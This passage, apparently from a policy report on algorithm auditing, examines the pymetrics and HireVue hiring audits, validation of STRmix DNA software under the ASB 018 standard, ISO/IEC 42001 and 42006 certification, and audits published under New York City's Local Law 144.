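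5. Do assumptions made while preparing the data undermine the test?

The auditors had unusually good access. They received the code for building models, including files from seven completed client projects and the full data for one of them. pymetrics chose five of the seven projects at random. The auditors had to assume that the material was genuine, but they watched an employee build and release a model, and the process matched the code they had seen.

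pymetrics paid for the audit. The contract, published as Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, set the price at $104,465, payable to the university in three instalments. The last was due within 30 days of the scheduled end of the work, and the final report within 60 days. Wilson and colleagues state that they had received all the money before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics couldn't withhold it if it disliked them. The company had no right to edit the report. It could, however, see a draft 30 days before publication, start fixing any faults and have the fixes mentioned.

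The auditors tried to keep their tests secret, and write that pymetrics knew only that they might use synthetic data. But the contract described one such test, training the system on a group made up entirely of white men. An auditor would ideally give less warning, though the warning wouldn't have helped the company much with the other questions.

The code applied the rule correctly, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs. When the auditors supplied skewed data, the system either corrected for the skew or failed to produce a model that could pass.

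The answers to the last two questions were less clear. The software did not stop an employee from releasing a model without testing it. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. The auditors also found that some groups had more missing game data than others. The company filled these gaps with the median value for all players. When the auditors tried other ways of filling them, the model still met the four-fifths rule at the cut-offs pymetrics normally used.

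The auditors were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to limits they describe at length. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. pymetrics was interested in examining these groups, but US regulators don't recognise them as protected. Choosing a less accurate model to make results fairer for Black women might have exposed the company to a legal dispute. The legal benchmark therefore left out a possible harm and gave the company a reason not to correct it.

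The audit also didn't cover whether the games identify people who would be good at the job. Christo Wilson, who led it, told HR Brew that he wasn't qualified to judge this because he isn't a cognitive scientist (*What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022).

The auditors confirmed only that pymetrics tested its models properly against one rule before releasing them, but the company described the result more broadly in public. According to the Wall Street Journal's *AI Could Cut Hiring Biases as Companies Make Push to Find Workers* (2022), pymetrics' chief executive, Frida Polli, said that Northeastern's experts had audited the algorithms to ensure that they don't inadvertently discriminate. The newspaper may have simplified her words.

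Four of the 2021 paper's eight authors, including Polli, were pymetrics employees. According to a note in the paper, these four contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors alone wrote the final report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, and published it with one section removed at pymetrics' request to protect proprietary information.

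Other researchers were impressed. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of "accountable AI done well". In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Alex Engler praises the audit's depth and openness, but points out that the auditors didn't disclose bias figures for the finished models. Without those figures, readers can't tell by how much the models passed.

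### The HireVue audit

O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, began its audit of HireVue with a much more open question, asking stakeholders how the company's assessments could fail them. But it concluded that the assessments "work as advertised", which is a judgement about HireVue's own claims. Like SMACTR, the audit combined a search for harm with a check on the company's promises.

ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020 without analysing HireVue's code or training data. This seems to have been a choice of method, because Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company had not limited the auditors' access. She said ORCAA had asked for details of HireVue's analyses but concentrated on how the algorithm affects people. So when ORCAA writes that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies" with the main legal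 standard, readers are largely relying on the company's own tests.

ORCAA did consider whether the software's scores matched those trained human reviewers would have given, and concluded that they did. But human reviewers can misjudge people, so this doesn't establish that high scorers do well in the job. HireVue hired an industrial psychologist for a separate audit, summarised in Landers Workforce Science's *HireVue IO Psychology Audit Executive Summary* (2021).

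HireVue paid ORCAA for its audit, but ORCAA's report doesn't mention the fee. Engler thinks it matters that academics with other sources of income did the more thorough audit, while a firm that depends on clients did the more limited one. That is plausible, but we can't separate the effect of money from that of expertise with only two cases. Wilson's team were computer scientists who examined code, whereas ORCAA specialises in drawing out people's concerns.

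The sharpest dispute was over how HireVue publicized the audit. Its press release (HireVue, 2021) quoted "work as advertised" and called the audited product "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It had encouraged the company to choose a challenging case because difficult examples are more informative. The audit also left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict results such as a candidate's future sales or performance reviews.

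HireVue's blog post *Industry leadership* quotes more of ORCAA's conclusion, which adds that the auditors found no "operational risks with respect to clients using them". HireVue's clients are employers, so this finding offered little reassurance to job applicants.

Engler and other critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. Kevin Parker, the company's chief executive, rejected the charge in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* and said he was proud of the outcome. Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the two sides had picked one with "substantial overlap" with the assessments most candidates take. The press release also specified that the audit covered early career hiring. These points about scope are fair, but they don't justify calling the case representative when the auditors had written that it might not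 be.

O'Neil said she could not comment. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that complaints about how HireVue released the results reflected a lack of legal standards, and suggested requiring companies to disclose audit reports as they do financial statements. If HireVue had published the report without conditions, readers could easily have compared it with the press release.

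Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, which offers a certification course for AI auditors, was harsher about both companies. He told HR Brew that they had bought "a consulting gig", because a real audit needs independent standards, certified practitioners and no feedback to the client. Few audits in this field would meet that definition. Ruling out feedback would also rule out some of their most useful results, such as HireVue's change to how it handled very short answers.

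### What happened to real applicants

Neither audit found a broken promise, although the pymetrics audit could have. If the code had miscalculated the impact ratio or used race as an input, the auditors would have seen the contradiction with the company's documents. But a company that expects to fail has little reason to volunteer. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear that an audit will uncover a problem the company can't fix, and that the company will then lose "plausible deniability". We therefore can't infer from two favourable reports how often companies keep their promises.

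The pymetrics case has an unusual sequel, which helps to show whether its promise was good enough. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million real applications that the company's models had scored between December 2018 and December 2022, a period that includes the audit. They first calculated selection rates for all the applications together, as pymetrics had done in its own research. They then examined each position separately, because US guidelines apply job by job. A position counted as having adverse impact on a group if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference in selection rates was statistically significant:

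| Group | Selection rate, all applications | Impact ratio, all applications | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Every group passes comfortably when the applications are pooled, but about one position in ten fails for Black applicants. Black applicants sent more than a quarter of their applications to those positions.

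Pooling results across jobs can hide failures because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of white and 42% of Black applicants are selected for one job, and 50% and 58% for another. If both jobs have the same number of applicants from each group, the pooled rates are 55% and 50%, an impact ratio of 0.91. The ratio for the first job alone is 0.70.

Pymetrics could have kept its promise and still produced these results. The company had promised that each model would pass on its test group before release, but a model that passes can still fail when the real applicants differ from the test group. Wilson and colleagues had warned of this in 2021, because they couldn't establish whether the test group was representative. They took some reassurance from the company's policy of rechecking models after release and replacing any that failed, but they hadn't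 audited that process.

The new figures are also limited, because only 40% of applicants gave their race and employers used the scores in different ways, so the study's cut-off for a rejection won't always match what happened. Even so, the gap between the audit and the outcomes is large enough to matter. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compared an audit to the safety tests a new car goes through before anyone drives it. The comparison is apt, because a car can pass those tests and still be dangerous on the road.

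An audit against a company's own policy can't show whether the policy is strict enough. Polli herself told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a "minimum standard for avoiding bias". Raghavan and Kim (2026) write that tests comparing selection rates raise further problems, including gaming, when developers build their models to pass them. Safety frameworks, in which developers of the most advanced AI set their own limits, also raise the question of whether a company's standards are strict enough.

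The company's promise also doesn't cover some harms. Bommasani and colleagues found that among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Because pymetrics reused applicants' game results for up to 330 days and used 42 of its models to screen people for more than one company, a rejection by one employer could guarantee a rejection by another.

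The four-fifths rule can't detect this because it compares groups, so an algorithm could pass even if the same few people of every race lost out everywhere. The researchers could measure it only because pymetrics voluntarily gave them its data. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they worry their findings will discourage other companies from sharing data.

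## Audit reports read against an industry standard

A company that writes its own benchmark can choose one it expects to meet. An industry standard, written by an outside body for the whole field, should prevent this, but only if a poor audit would fail it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, by Angela Jin, Alexander Asemota and colleagues, is the closest study of this question. It examines software that crime laboratories use to interpret DNA, comparing five audit reports with the American standard for such audits. All five could count as compliant but fell short of the standard's own aims.

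### What the software calculates

A swab from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people, and some of it may have degraded. Since 2009, US courts have heard evidence from probabilistic genotyping software, which uses statistical models to interpret such samples. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that 91 American labs were using it and that labs worldwide had used it in more than 690,000 cases.

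An analyst enters the crime-scene profile, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then compares two hypotheses. For a three-person mixture, these might be that the suspect and two unknown people contributed, or that three unknown people did. The result is a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = P(DNA data | suspect and two unknown people) / P(DNA data | three unknown people)

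A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if an unknown person did. It doesn't mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed. If the other evidence put those odds at 1 to 10,000, the DNA result would raise them to 1 to 10.

A likelihood ratio (LR) above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed to the sample, and an LR below 1 is evidence that they did not. A false positive is therefore an LR above 1 for someone who did not contribute, and a false negative is an LR below 1 for someone who did.

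### The standard and the courts

A lab must test the software on samples whose contributors are known before using it in real cases. Forensic scientists call this internal validation, and Jin and colleagues treat it as an audit. One goal is to establish a range of samples on which the software performs acceptably, described by features such as the number of contributors and the amount of DNA.

The benchmark is ASB 018, the *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), from the Standards Board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS). The AAFS founded the board in 2015, after a National Academy of Sciences report found widespread failings in forensic science and called for standards. The Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), a separate body that proposes standards, wrote the first draft, *Validation Standards for Probabilistic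 Genotyping Systems*, and the board's DNA committee revised it.

Compliance with a standard can help prosecutors get evidence admitted. Federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury, and one factor they consider is whether standards govern the technique. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court in Pennsylvania found that the software complied with ASB 018 and an older set of guidelines, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence.

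Validation can also help defendants. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) and *United States v. Johnston* (2025), courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range the labs themselves had validated. A defendant can make this argument much more easily if the lab has stated a range.

### A deliberately generous reading

Jin and colleagues took their five reports from a repository kept by the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors. The reports date from 2016 to 2024, run to more than 280 pages and all concern versions of STRmix. Two come from New York City's medical examiner, and the others come from the Colorado Bureau of Investigation, the Palm Beach County sheriff and the Maryland State Police.

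Jin listed every relevant statement in the standard that uses "shall", its word for a mandatory requirement, and looked in each report for something that could satisfy it. Where the wording was ambiguous, the researchers adopted the most permissive reading. Here are some of the results:

| What ASB 018 says a lab shall do | What is enough on the permissive reading |
|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision | Some part of the report addresses each one |
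| Evaluate the inputs that users choose | One experiment that changes an input |
| "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors | Some part of the report considers its effect on the software's behaviour |
| Perform "sufficient" studies to address variability | A test on two samples that captures one source of variability |
| Evaluate sample types and numbers in light of the intended use | A claim in the report that the samples were appropriate |

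Another requirement is that a lab's own validation must not go beyond the conditions covered by "developmental" validation, the earlier testing that is usually the software maker's responsibility. But the standard defines developmental validation so broadly that the lab's own tests could count as part of it, and on that reading the requirement is impossible to breach.

The researchers then inferred the standard's aims from its text and an official factsheet, and compared them with what the labs had done at five stages: deciding what to audit, setting expectations, measuring performance, judging the results and reporting them.

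### Testing the software without its user

Analysts often misjudge the number of contributors, and this can greatly change the likelihood ratio. In New York's 2021 validation, they underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives came from such samples. But the Palm Beach and Maryland labs gave the software the true number when they measured how well it distinguished contributors from non-contributors. Nobody knows the true number in a real case, so these tests probably made the software look more reliable than it is in use.

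ASB 018 permits this partly because it defines the system as "software, or software and hardware", which leaves out the analyst. It also puts performance and user inputs in separate clauses. A lab can "address" accuracy using the true number of contributors, then "consider" wrong numbers by changing the input for a few samples and noting whether the LR rises or falls. The standard doesn't require the lab to measure how often a wrong estimate leads to a wrong result.

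New York's 2021 report says a "trained analyst" would notice certain odd results and rerun the software correctly. Experienced staff may well do so, but the lab didn't test whether they would.

It is also unclear how much of Colorado's validation the lab did itself. Its quality director wrote that ESR, the developer of STRmix, had submitted the summary and data files. ASB 018 states that the laboratory "shall validate" the software but doesn't specify which tests its own staff must run. If ESR ran the tests, the lab's analysts may not have taken part.

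### Results without a pass mark

ASB 018 defines validation partly as showing that a process meets "predetermined specifications", but no clause requires a lab to write any, and the word "address" doesn't imply a threshold. The Maryland lab's worst measured error rates were 1.3% for false positives and 16% for false negatives, and it concluded that the software had performed "as expected". It had not said beforehand what it expected, so a reader can't tell whether it would also have accepted a rate of 30%.

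Other reports describe good results as "high", "close" or "intuitive". Two auditors could easily disagree about whether a result is intuitive, and the accountants' tests for suitable criteria are meant to exclude that kind of inconsistency. None of the five reports mentions what error rates prosecutors or defence lawyers would accept.

In its 2016 report, New York's lab wrote that false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". This is partly right, because people can share DNA features by chance or through kinship, so even a good statistical model will sometimes point to the wrong person. But validation is meant to find which samples produce such errors too often for the result to be reliable.

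None of the labs used its observed errors to limit which samples the software may analyse. Some chose to report a range of likelihood ratios, such as 0.001 to 1,000, as inconclusive. This keeps weak false positives out of the evidence, but a likelihood ratio of a million for an innocent person would still reach the jury. Colorado's lab responded to several false negatives by advising analysts to "exhibit caution".

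The standard repeatedly states that validation should reveal a system's "limitations", but it doesn't define the word or require a lab to list any. The factsheet is clearer because it describes limits on the range of DNA profiles for which the software works well, but nobody audits a lab against it.

### Samples and records

The number of samples varied widely between labs. Maryland's main performance test used 30 two-person and 17 five-person mixtures, while New York's 2021 test used 169 and 40. To check precision, or how much the LR changes when the software reanalyses the same data, Maryland used one four-person sample and New York used eight. None of the labs explained why its numbers were "sufficient".

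A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each mixture gives one right or wrong answer. A lab that tests 17 mixtures and sees no errors can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 16%. With 40 mixtures the limit is about 7%, and with 169 it is under 2%. (Real validations make several comparisons per mixture, so these figures are only illustrative.)

The choice of samples also matters. Labs often receive mixtures of DNA from relatives, which are more likely to produce false positives because relatives share more DNA than strangers do. Colorado and Maryland created such mixtures for their tests. The other three reports mention only "varying" amounts of shared DNA, which describes almost any set of mixtures.

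Such descriptions also make the reports hard to check. New York's 2016 report charts results for non-contributors, including several false positives, but doesn't give their exact values. ASB 018 requires labs to document and keep their studies, but only recommends documenting the results in a way that lets others reproduce them.

### What the drafters had been told

Commenters had warned the AAFS Standards Board about many of these problems before it published the standard. In the first round of public comments, one person feared that labs could satisfy the text with "wholly inadequate" studies. The board replied that this was a "non-actionable comment" because it gave no specifics.

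Several other commenters wanted the standard to require particular tests, such as tests on mixtures of relatives, and the board rejected some of these proposals as "overly proscriptive". It later added a clause on comparing multiple hypotheses and said the clause would cover relatedness, but the published version doesn't mention relatives.

One commenter asked for either a minimum number of samples or a rule for how a lab decides it has tested enough. The board reasonably answered that no single minimum would suit every lab. For instance, a lab might test only a few four-person mixtures before concluding that it shouldn't interpret them. That answer doesn't address the request for a rule, which would have let each lab choose its own number and required it to explain the choice.

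Another commenter wanted an independent laboratory to repeat any validation done by the software's developer. The board marked the comment as accepted, but the published standard contains no such requirement.

In the second round, in late 2018, the AAFS Standards Board made one real improvement by changing "should" to "shall" in the clause on overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors. This made the clause mandatory, but it remained vague because it kept the verb "consider". The board refused to make the standard retroactive or to require comparisons between rival programs.

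### How much five reports can show

Jin and colleagues found only five validation reports in the repository, though they would expect roughly 100 to exist because 91 American labs use STRmix. The labs had relied on the same older guidelines and on a template from STRmix's developers, so the similarities between the reports may not extend to other products. Cybergenetics, which makes the rival program TrueAllele, has published its own document on the standard, *TrueAllele® Casework System* (2023), but the study doesn't examine that program.

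Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018. Three of the others predate the standard, and New York's 2021 report doesn't mention it. The study therefore shows what the standard would allow, but not that it made any lab's audit worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that labs with older reports believed those reports complied, since none uploaded a revised version. This inference is weak because the repository is voluntary and the standard only advises labs to review earlier validations.

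A strict assessor might also have failed some of the reports. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* records that a group of labs including the Texas Department of Public Safety's in Austin had implemented ASB 018 only partially from October 2023 to May 2025. The provisions they had not yet implemented concerned documentation and proof of conformance. On the permissive reading, a lab meets the basic documentation requirement just by having a report. That reading is a realistic possibility because ASB 018 leaves approval of the conformance documents to the lab's own technical leader.

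The standard's aims, as Jin and colleagues describe them, are also partly an interpretation. They drew on AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, which includes a warning that such factsheets aren't intended to interpret the standards. Their main point still holds, because the standard's definition of internal validation includes determining the system's limitations.

Two of the five researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this software, which gives them useful knowledge and a professional stake in the debate. The study also can't show whether a lab's weak validation led to a wrongful conviction. That would take a harm audit of real cases, where the truth is much harder to establish than in a test mixture.

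### The proposed repairs

Jin and colleagues want standards bodies to state their goals in detail and then check whether an audit could comply without achieving them. They recommend three additions to the requirements:

1. Who must do each task, so that a lab can't leave its validation to the developer.
2. The least that an auditor must do, in place of verbs such as "address" and "consider".
3. The intermediate steps, such as writing down which samples the lab plans to analyse and what performance it will accept.

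The third would probably help most. The board wouldn't have to impose one error limit on every lab, which addresses much of the worry about being too prescriptive. A lab could still choose a lax limit, just as a hiring company could lower its own fairness target, but a judge could see the limit and ask about it.

They also recommend involving people other than a standard's users, in this case defence lawyers and independent DNA experts. Labs naturally want flexibility, and a standard that fits their existing habits may do little more than endorse those habits. Four of the five reports could count as compliant even though they either predate ASB 018 or don't mention it.

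These changes would make compliance more informative but would not change the standard's aims. Jin and colleagues leave the question of whether those aims are adequate to future research.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

ASB 018 calls for auditors to test a product, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for AI governance, applies to an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which it develops or uses AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with an annual audit to check that the management system still works.

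The standard requires an organisation to assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, to assess its impact on them. But it leaves context, contracts or the law to determine which risks are unacceptable. In principle, the maker of the invented hiring tool could identify the risk that the tool rejects more qualified women than men, record its reasons for accepting that risk, review the decision every year and keep its certificate. The standard sets no limit on the gap in rejections, though a law against discrimination might stop the maker.

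*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that the organisation has a documented and audited process for managing AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The standard is also not one of the European "harmonised" standards that let a company presume it meets EU law. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, describes accredited certification in similarly limited terms, as a way to show that a competent and impartial body has assessed the management system.

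A general duty to assess a risk, like the word "address" in ASB 018, does not specify which test to run. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the auditing firm Eticas, illustrates this with published results for an early version of GPT-4. The test measured how often the model revealed an email address that someone had entered into the conversation. The model did so 0% of the time when shown no examples of such a leak, 51% when shown one and 84% when shown three. A company that ran only the test with no examples could truthfully record that it had assessed the risk and found no leaks.

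Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore want auditors to use defined tests, measures and severity bands, and to report the worst result rather than the average. Their diagnosis seems right, though Eticas sells audits and keeps most of its own severity thresholds private. Another option is the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire about a system's technical properties. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts it with ISO/IEC 42001, which focuses on the organisation.

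A management certificate is still useful, because a company with no record of its AI systems, and nobody responsible for their risks, will struggle to find or fix harm. But it is unclear how far good management improves outcomes. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a method for evaluating both an organisation's processes and its systems' results, and tried it on a document-tagging tool and a housing assistance tool. They assume that better processes shape better results, and say that proving it would take long studies across different fields. Until somebody does those studies, a certificate gives some reason to expect fewer harmful systems but doesn't show how many there are.

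### The rules for certifiers

Since July 2025, a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set competence and independence requirements for the firms that award these certificates. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to the general rules for certifying management systems. It can make certificates more consistent, but it doesn't change what they cover.

The January 2025 final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) bars certifiers from advising their certification clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. Certifiers also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They can teach generic public courses and visit a client beforehand to settle the audit's scope and check that the client is ready.

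The draft also requires certifiers to define what their staff must know about AI, the relevant law and the client's business. A team can combine its expertise, so no one member needs to know all of this. An annex bases the length of an audit on how many people work on the client's AI systems, with adjustments for other factors.

These are sensible protections against a certifier assessing its own work, but they don't remove its incentive to please a paying client. Although ISO/IEC (2025) classifies certification as a "third-party" activity, it is a second-party audit under the classification based on contracts, because the company hires the certifier.

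Certifiers must also have insurance or an equivalent arrangement covering injury, property damage and financial loss. According to a note in the draft, "this is not product liability". The arrangement covers damage resulting from a breach of the management standard, so someone harmed by a certified company's AI can't assume that it will pay. A company that wants a mark of conformity on the AI product itself needs a separate product certification scheme, which can take the management certificate into account.

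### Who sits on the committees

Any individual, company or other organisation with a material interest can join the AAFS Standards Board's committees. The board must also follow American National Standards Institute (ANSI) rules that call for balance and forbid any one interest to dominate. According to Forensic Magazine's *AAFS Publishes New Probabilistic Genotyping Standard*, input from forensic scientists, lawyers, academics and manufacturers was considered in the process for ASB 018.

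Readers of the standard can't see how that balance worked out. When a member of the drafting group asked the board to correct the spelling of her name, the board replied that it no longer printed acknowledgements in any of its documents. Members of the public could comment only if they proposed a specific change to the text. This rule makes a committee's work manageable but favours people who can draft technical clauses over people who can only describe what went wrong.

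SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, produced ISO/IEC 42006. ANSI provides the subcommittee's secretariat. National standards bodies take part in its work, and other international organisations, including non-governmental ones, can contribute through formal links. The foreword names the subcommittee but not its members or their employers, so readers can't tell from it how many members worked for companies that seek certification or firms that sell it.

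Some of the institutions involved have a financial interest in the standard's success. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page offers the standard, training, a pre-certification assessment and certification. BSI is also Britain's national standards body and represents the country at ISO. In the United States, ANAB, which belongs to ANSI, charges certifiers for accreditation. None of this shows that either organisation weakened the text, and both would lose business if certificates became worthless. But certifiers can sell more certificates if many companies can meet the standard, and the people a system harms have no comparable income to spend on committee work.

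## What New York's mandatory bias audits show

On paper, New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited. Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021, bars an employer from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law in July 2023.

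### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give applicants, or employees seeking promotion, a score, classification or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which collects the law, the agency's rules and its guidance, gives this phrase a narrow meaning. An employer must do at least one of these things:

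1. Rely on the tool's output alone.
2. Give the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. Use the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement.

The law covers a tool if an employer gives its score 40% of the weight in a decision and two interviews 30% each. If the employer gives the score and a single interview 50% each, the law doesn't seem to cover the tool, because its score no longer counts for more than every other factor. The law also doesn't cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite, since those people haven't yet applied for a specific job.

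Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out. They don't have to register their tools or explain to the city why a tool is exempt.

For the 2024 study *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues analysed public comments on the draft rules and examined auditors' experiences with the law. According to *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, that study shows how industry lobbying shaped which tools the law covers and helped keep its focus on race and sex, leaving out disability, pregnancy and age. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected that the draft rule covered fewer tools than the Council's text.

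DCWP didn't always give in to the pressure. In the comments published with its *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, one person asked the agency to strike "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from the definition. The final rule keeps both terms, and in the last round of changes the agency widened its description of the techniques they cover. But it also kept the three conditions on how employers use the output. Those conditions matter more because an employer can change how it weighs a score much more easily than it can change the software.

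### What the auditor must calculate

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each of the two sexes, the seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

Many tools only produce a score, and the employer chooses the cutoff. For these, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the full sample's median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring group.

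The median spares the auditor from having to know each employer's cutoff, but it can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Here is an invented tool that scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Score in the top 200 | 150 | 50 | 0.33 |

An employer that interviews only the top 200 would interview three men for every woman, and could still publish a perfect ratio. The ratio can also show a disparity when the employer's decisions have none. If 600 men and 400 women scored above the median, the published ratio would be 0.67. But if the employer used the tool only to reject the bottom 200, and that group had 100 men and 100 women, it would reject men and women at the same rate.

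In the 2023 paper *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*, Filippi and colleagues examined the measure the city first proposed for scoring tools and the one it adopted. They proposed alternatives that, they argue, handle differently shaped score distributions better and account for cutoffs. Gerchick and colleagues likewise want auditors to report gaps at every point in the distribution. Either change would have exposed the gap in the invented example.

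Local Law 144 does not set a minimum impact ratio for employers. The City of New York's guidance states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". In the city's example of a scoring audit, a tool rates applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median, giving Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published these results and gave applicants the required notice would comply with the law.

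The notice also gives applicants little leverage. It must tell them how to request a different selection process, but the rules don't require employers to provide one.

Other laws do forbid discrimination, and an employer with a ratio of 0.33 could be breaking them. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a change to state law under which an employer may have to show that a practice with a discriminatory effect is a business necessity and that no less discriminatory practice would meet the same need. A published audit could help a rejected applicant bring such a case. This is a benefit of disclosure, but it also gives an employer with bad figures a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

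### Null compliance

Researchers who looked for the audits found few. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched systematically for audit reports and the notices that employers must give applicants. Gerchick and colleagues report that they found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices.

An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, or might give the software's score too little weight for the law to apply. It might have posted the audit on a page that is hard to find, since employers put them in many places. Or it might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because the absence of an audit can't establish a breach. The term is a useful corrective to articles claiming that everyone ignores the law. But the same uncertainty means that the city can't infer from a small number of known breaches that most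 employers comply.

Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, searched for longer. They checked the websites of employers, software vendors and auditors periodically for 18 months from July 2023, spending hundreds of hours. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

These numbers differ from the 13 reports in the earlier study partly because the search was later and wider, and partly because of how the researchers counted. Gerchick and colleagues counted a new report for each combination of publisher, vendor, auditor and year, so a company that published in both 2023 and 2024 appears twice. One report can contain several audits, each covering a particular tool and job. The 44 reports came from only 31 organisations, some of which were vendors.

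The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software. We can't calculate a rate of non-compliance from these figures, because much of that software may fall outside the law and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

Even published audits can disappear. Some employers posted the new year's audit at the same web address as the old one, overwriting it. One report vanished before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they dropped it from the study. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that a tool remains in use. Employers may have stopped using some of the tools covered by the other 12, or the researchers may have missed the newer reports.

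### What the published audits contain

The audits look better or worse depending on whether researchers count individual impact ratios or whole audits. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios and found that 96% were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits they examined contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

These findings can be reconciled. A full audit of a selection tool has 23 ratios, three of which are 1 by definition because they belong to the most-selected group in each comparison. If each of the other 20 had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, and the chances were independent, about 56% of audits would have at least one low ratio. The two samples differ and the ratios aren't independent, but the calculation shows why one low ratio in an audit is weak evidence of discrimination.

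A single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In the city's example of a résumé screening tool, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.79 for Native American women. The tool selected seven of 17. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native American women do here, but must explain the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate. This avoids some false alarms, but it means the smallest groups often have no ratio.

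The low ratios in the Gerchick study all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, not from comparing men with women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the rate for a non-white group was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The remaining cases had no clear pattern.

A more basic problem is that readers often can't tell whose hiring the figures describe. The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hired for different kinds of job. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues showed that combining data across jobs can hide the positions in which a group does badly. Combining data across employers can also hide an employer that sets an unusually harsh cutoff.

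Some employers appear to have published the same results. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools by the same auditor, DCI Consulting Group, with many identical figures. Gerchick and colleagues call these "silent duplicates" because the reports do not mention the duplication. Pooled data could explain the matching figures without any breach of the rules, but an applicant who reads Burlington's audit will reasonably assume that the results are Burlington's own.

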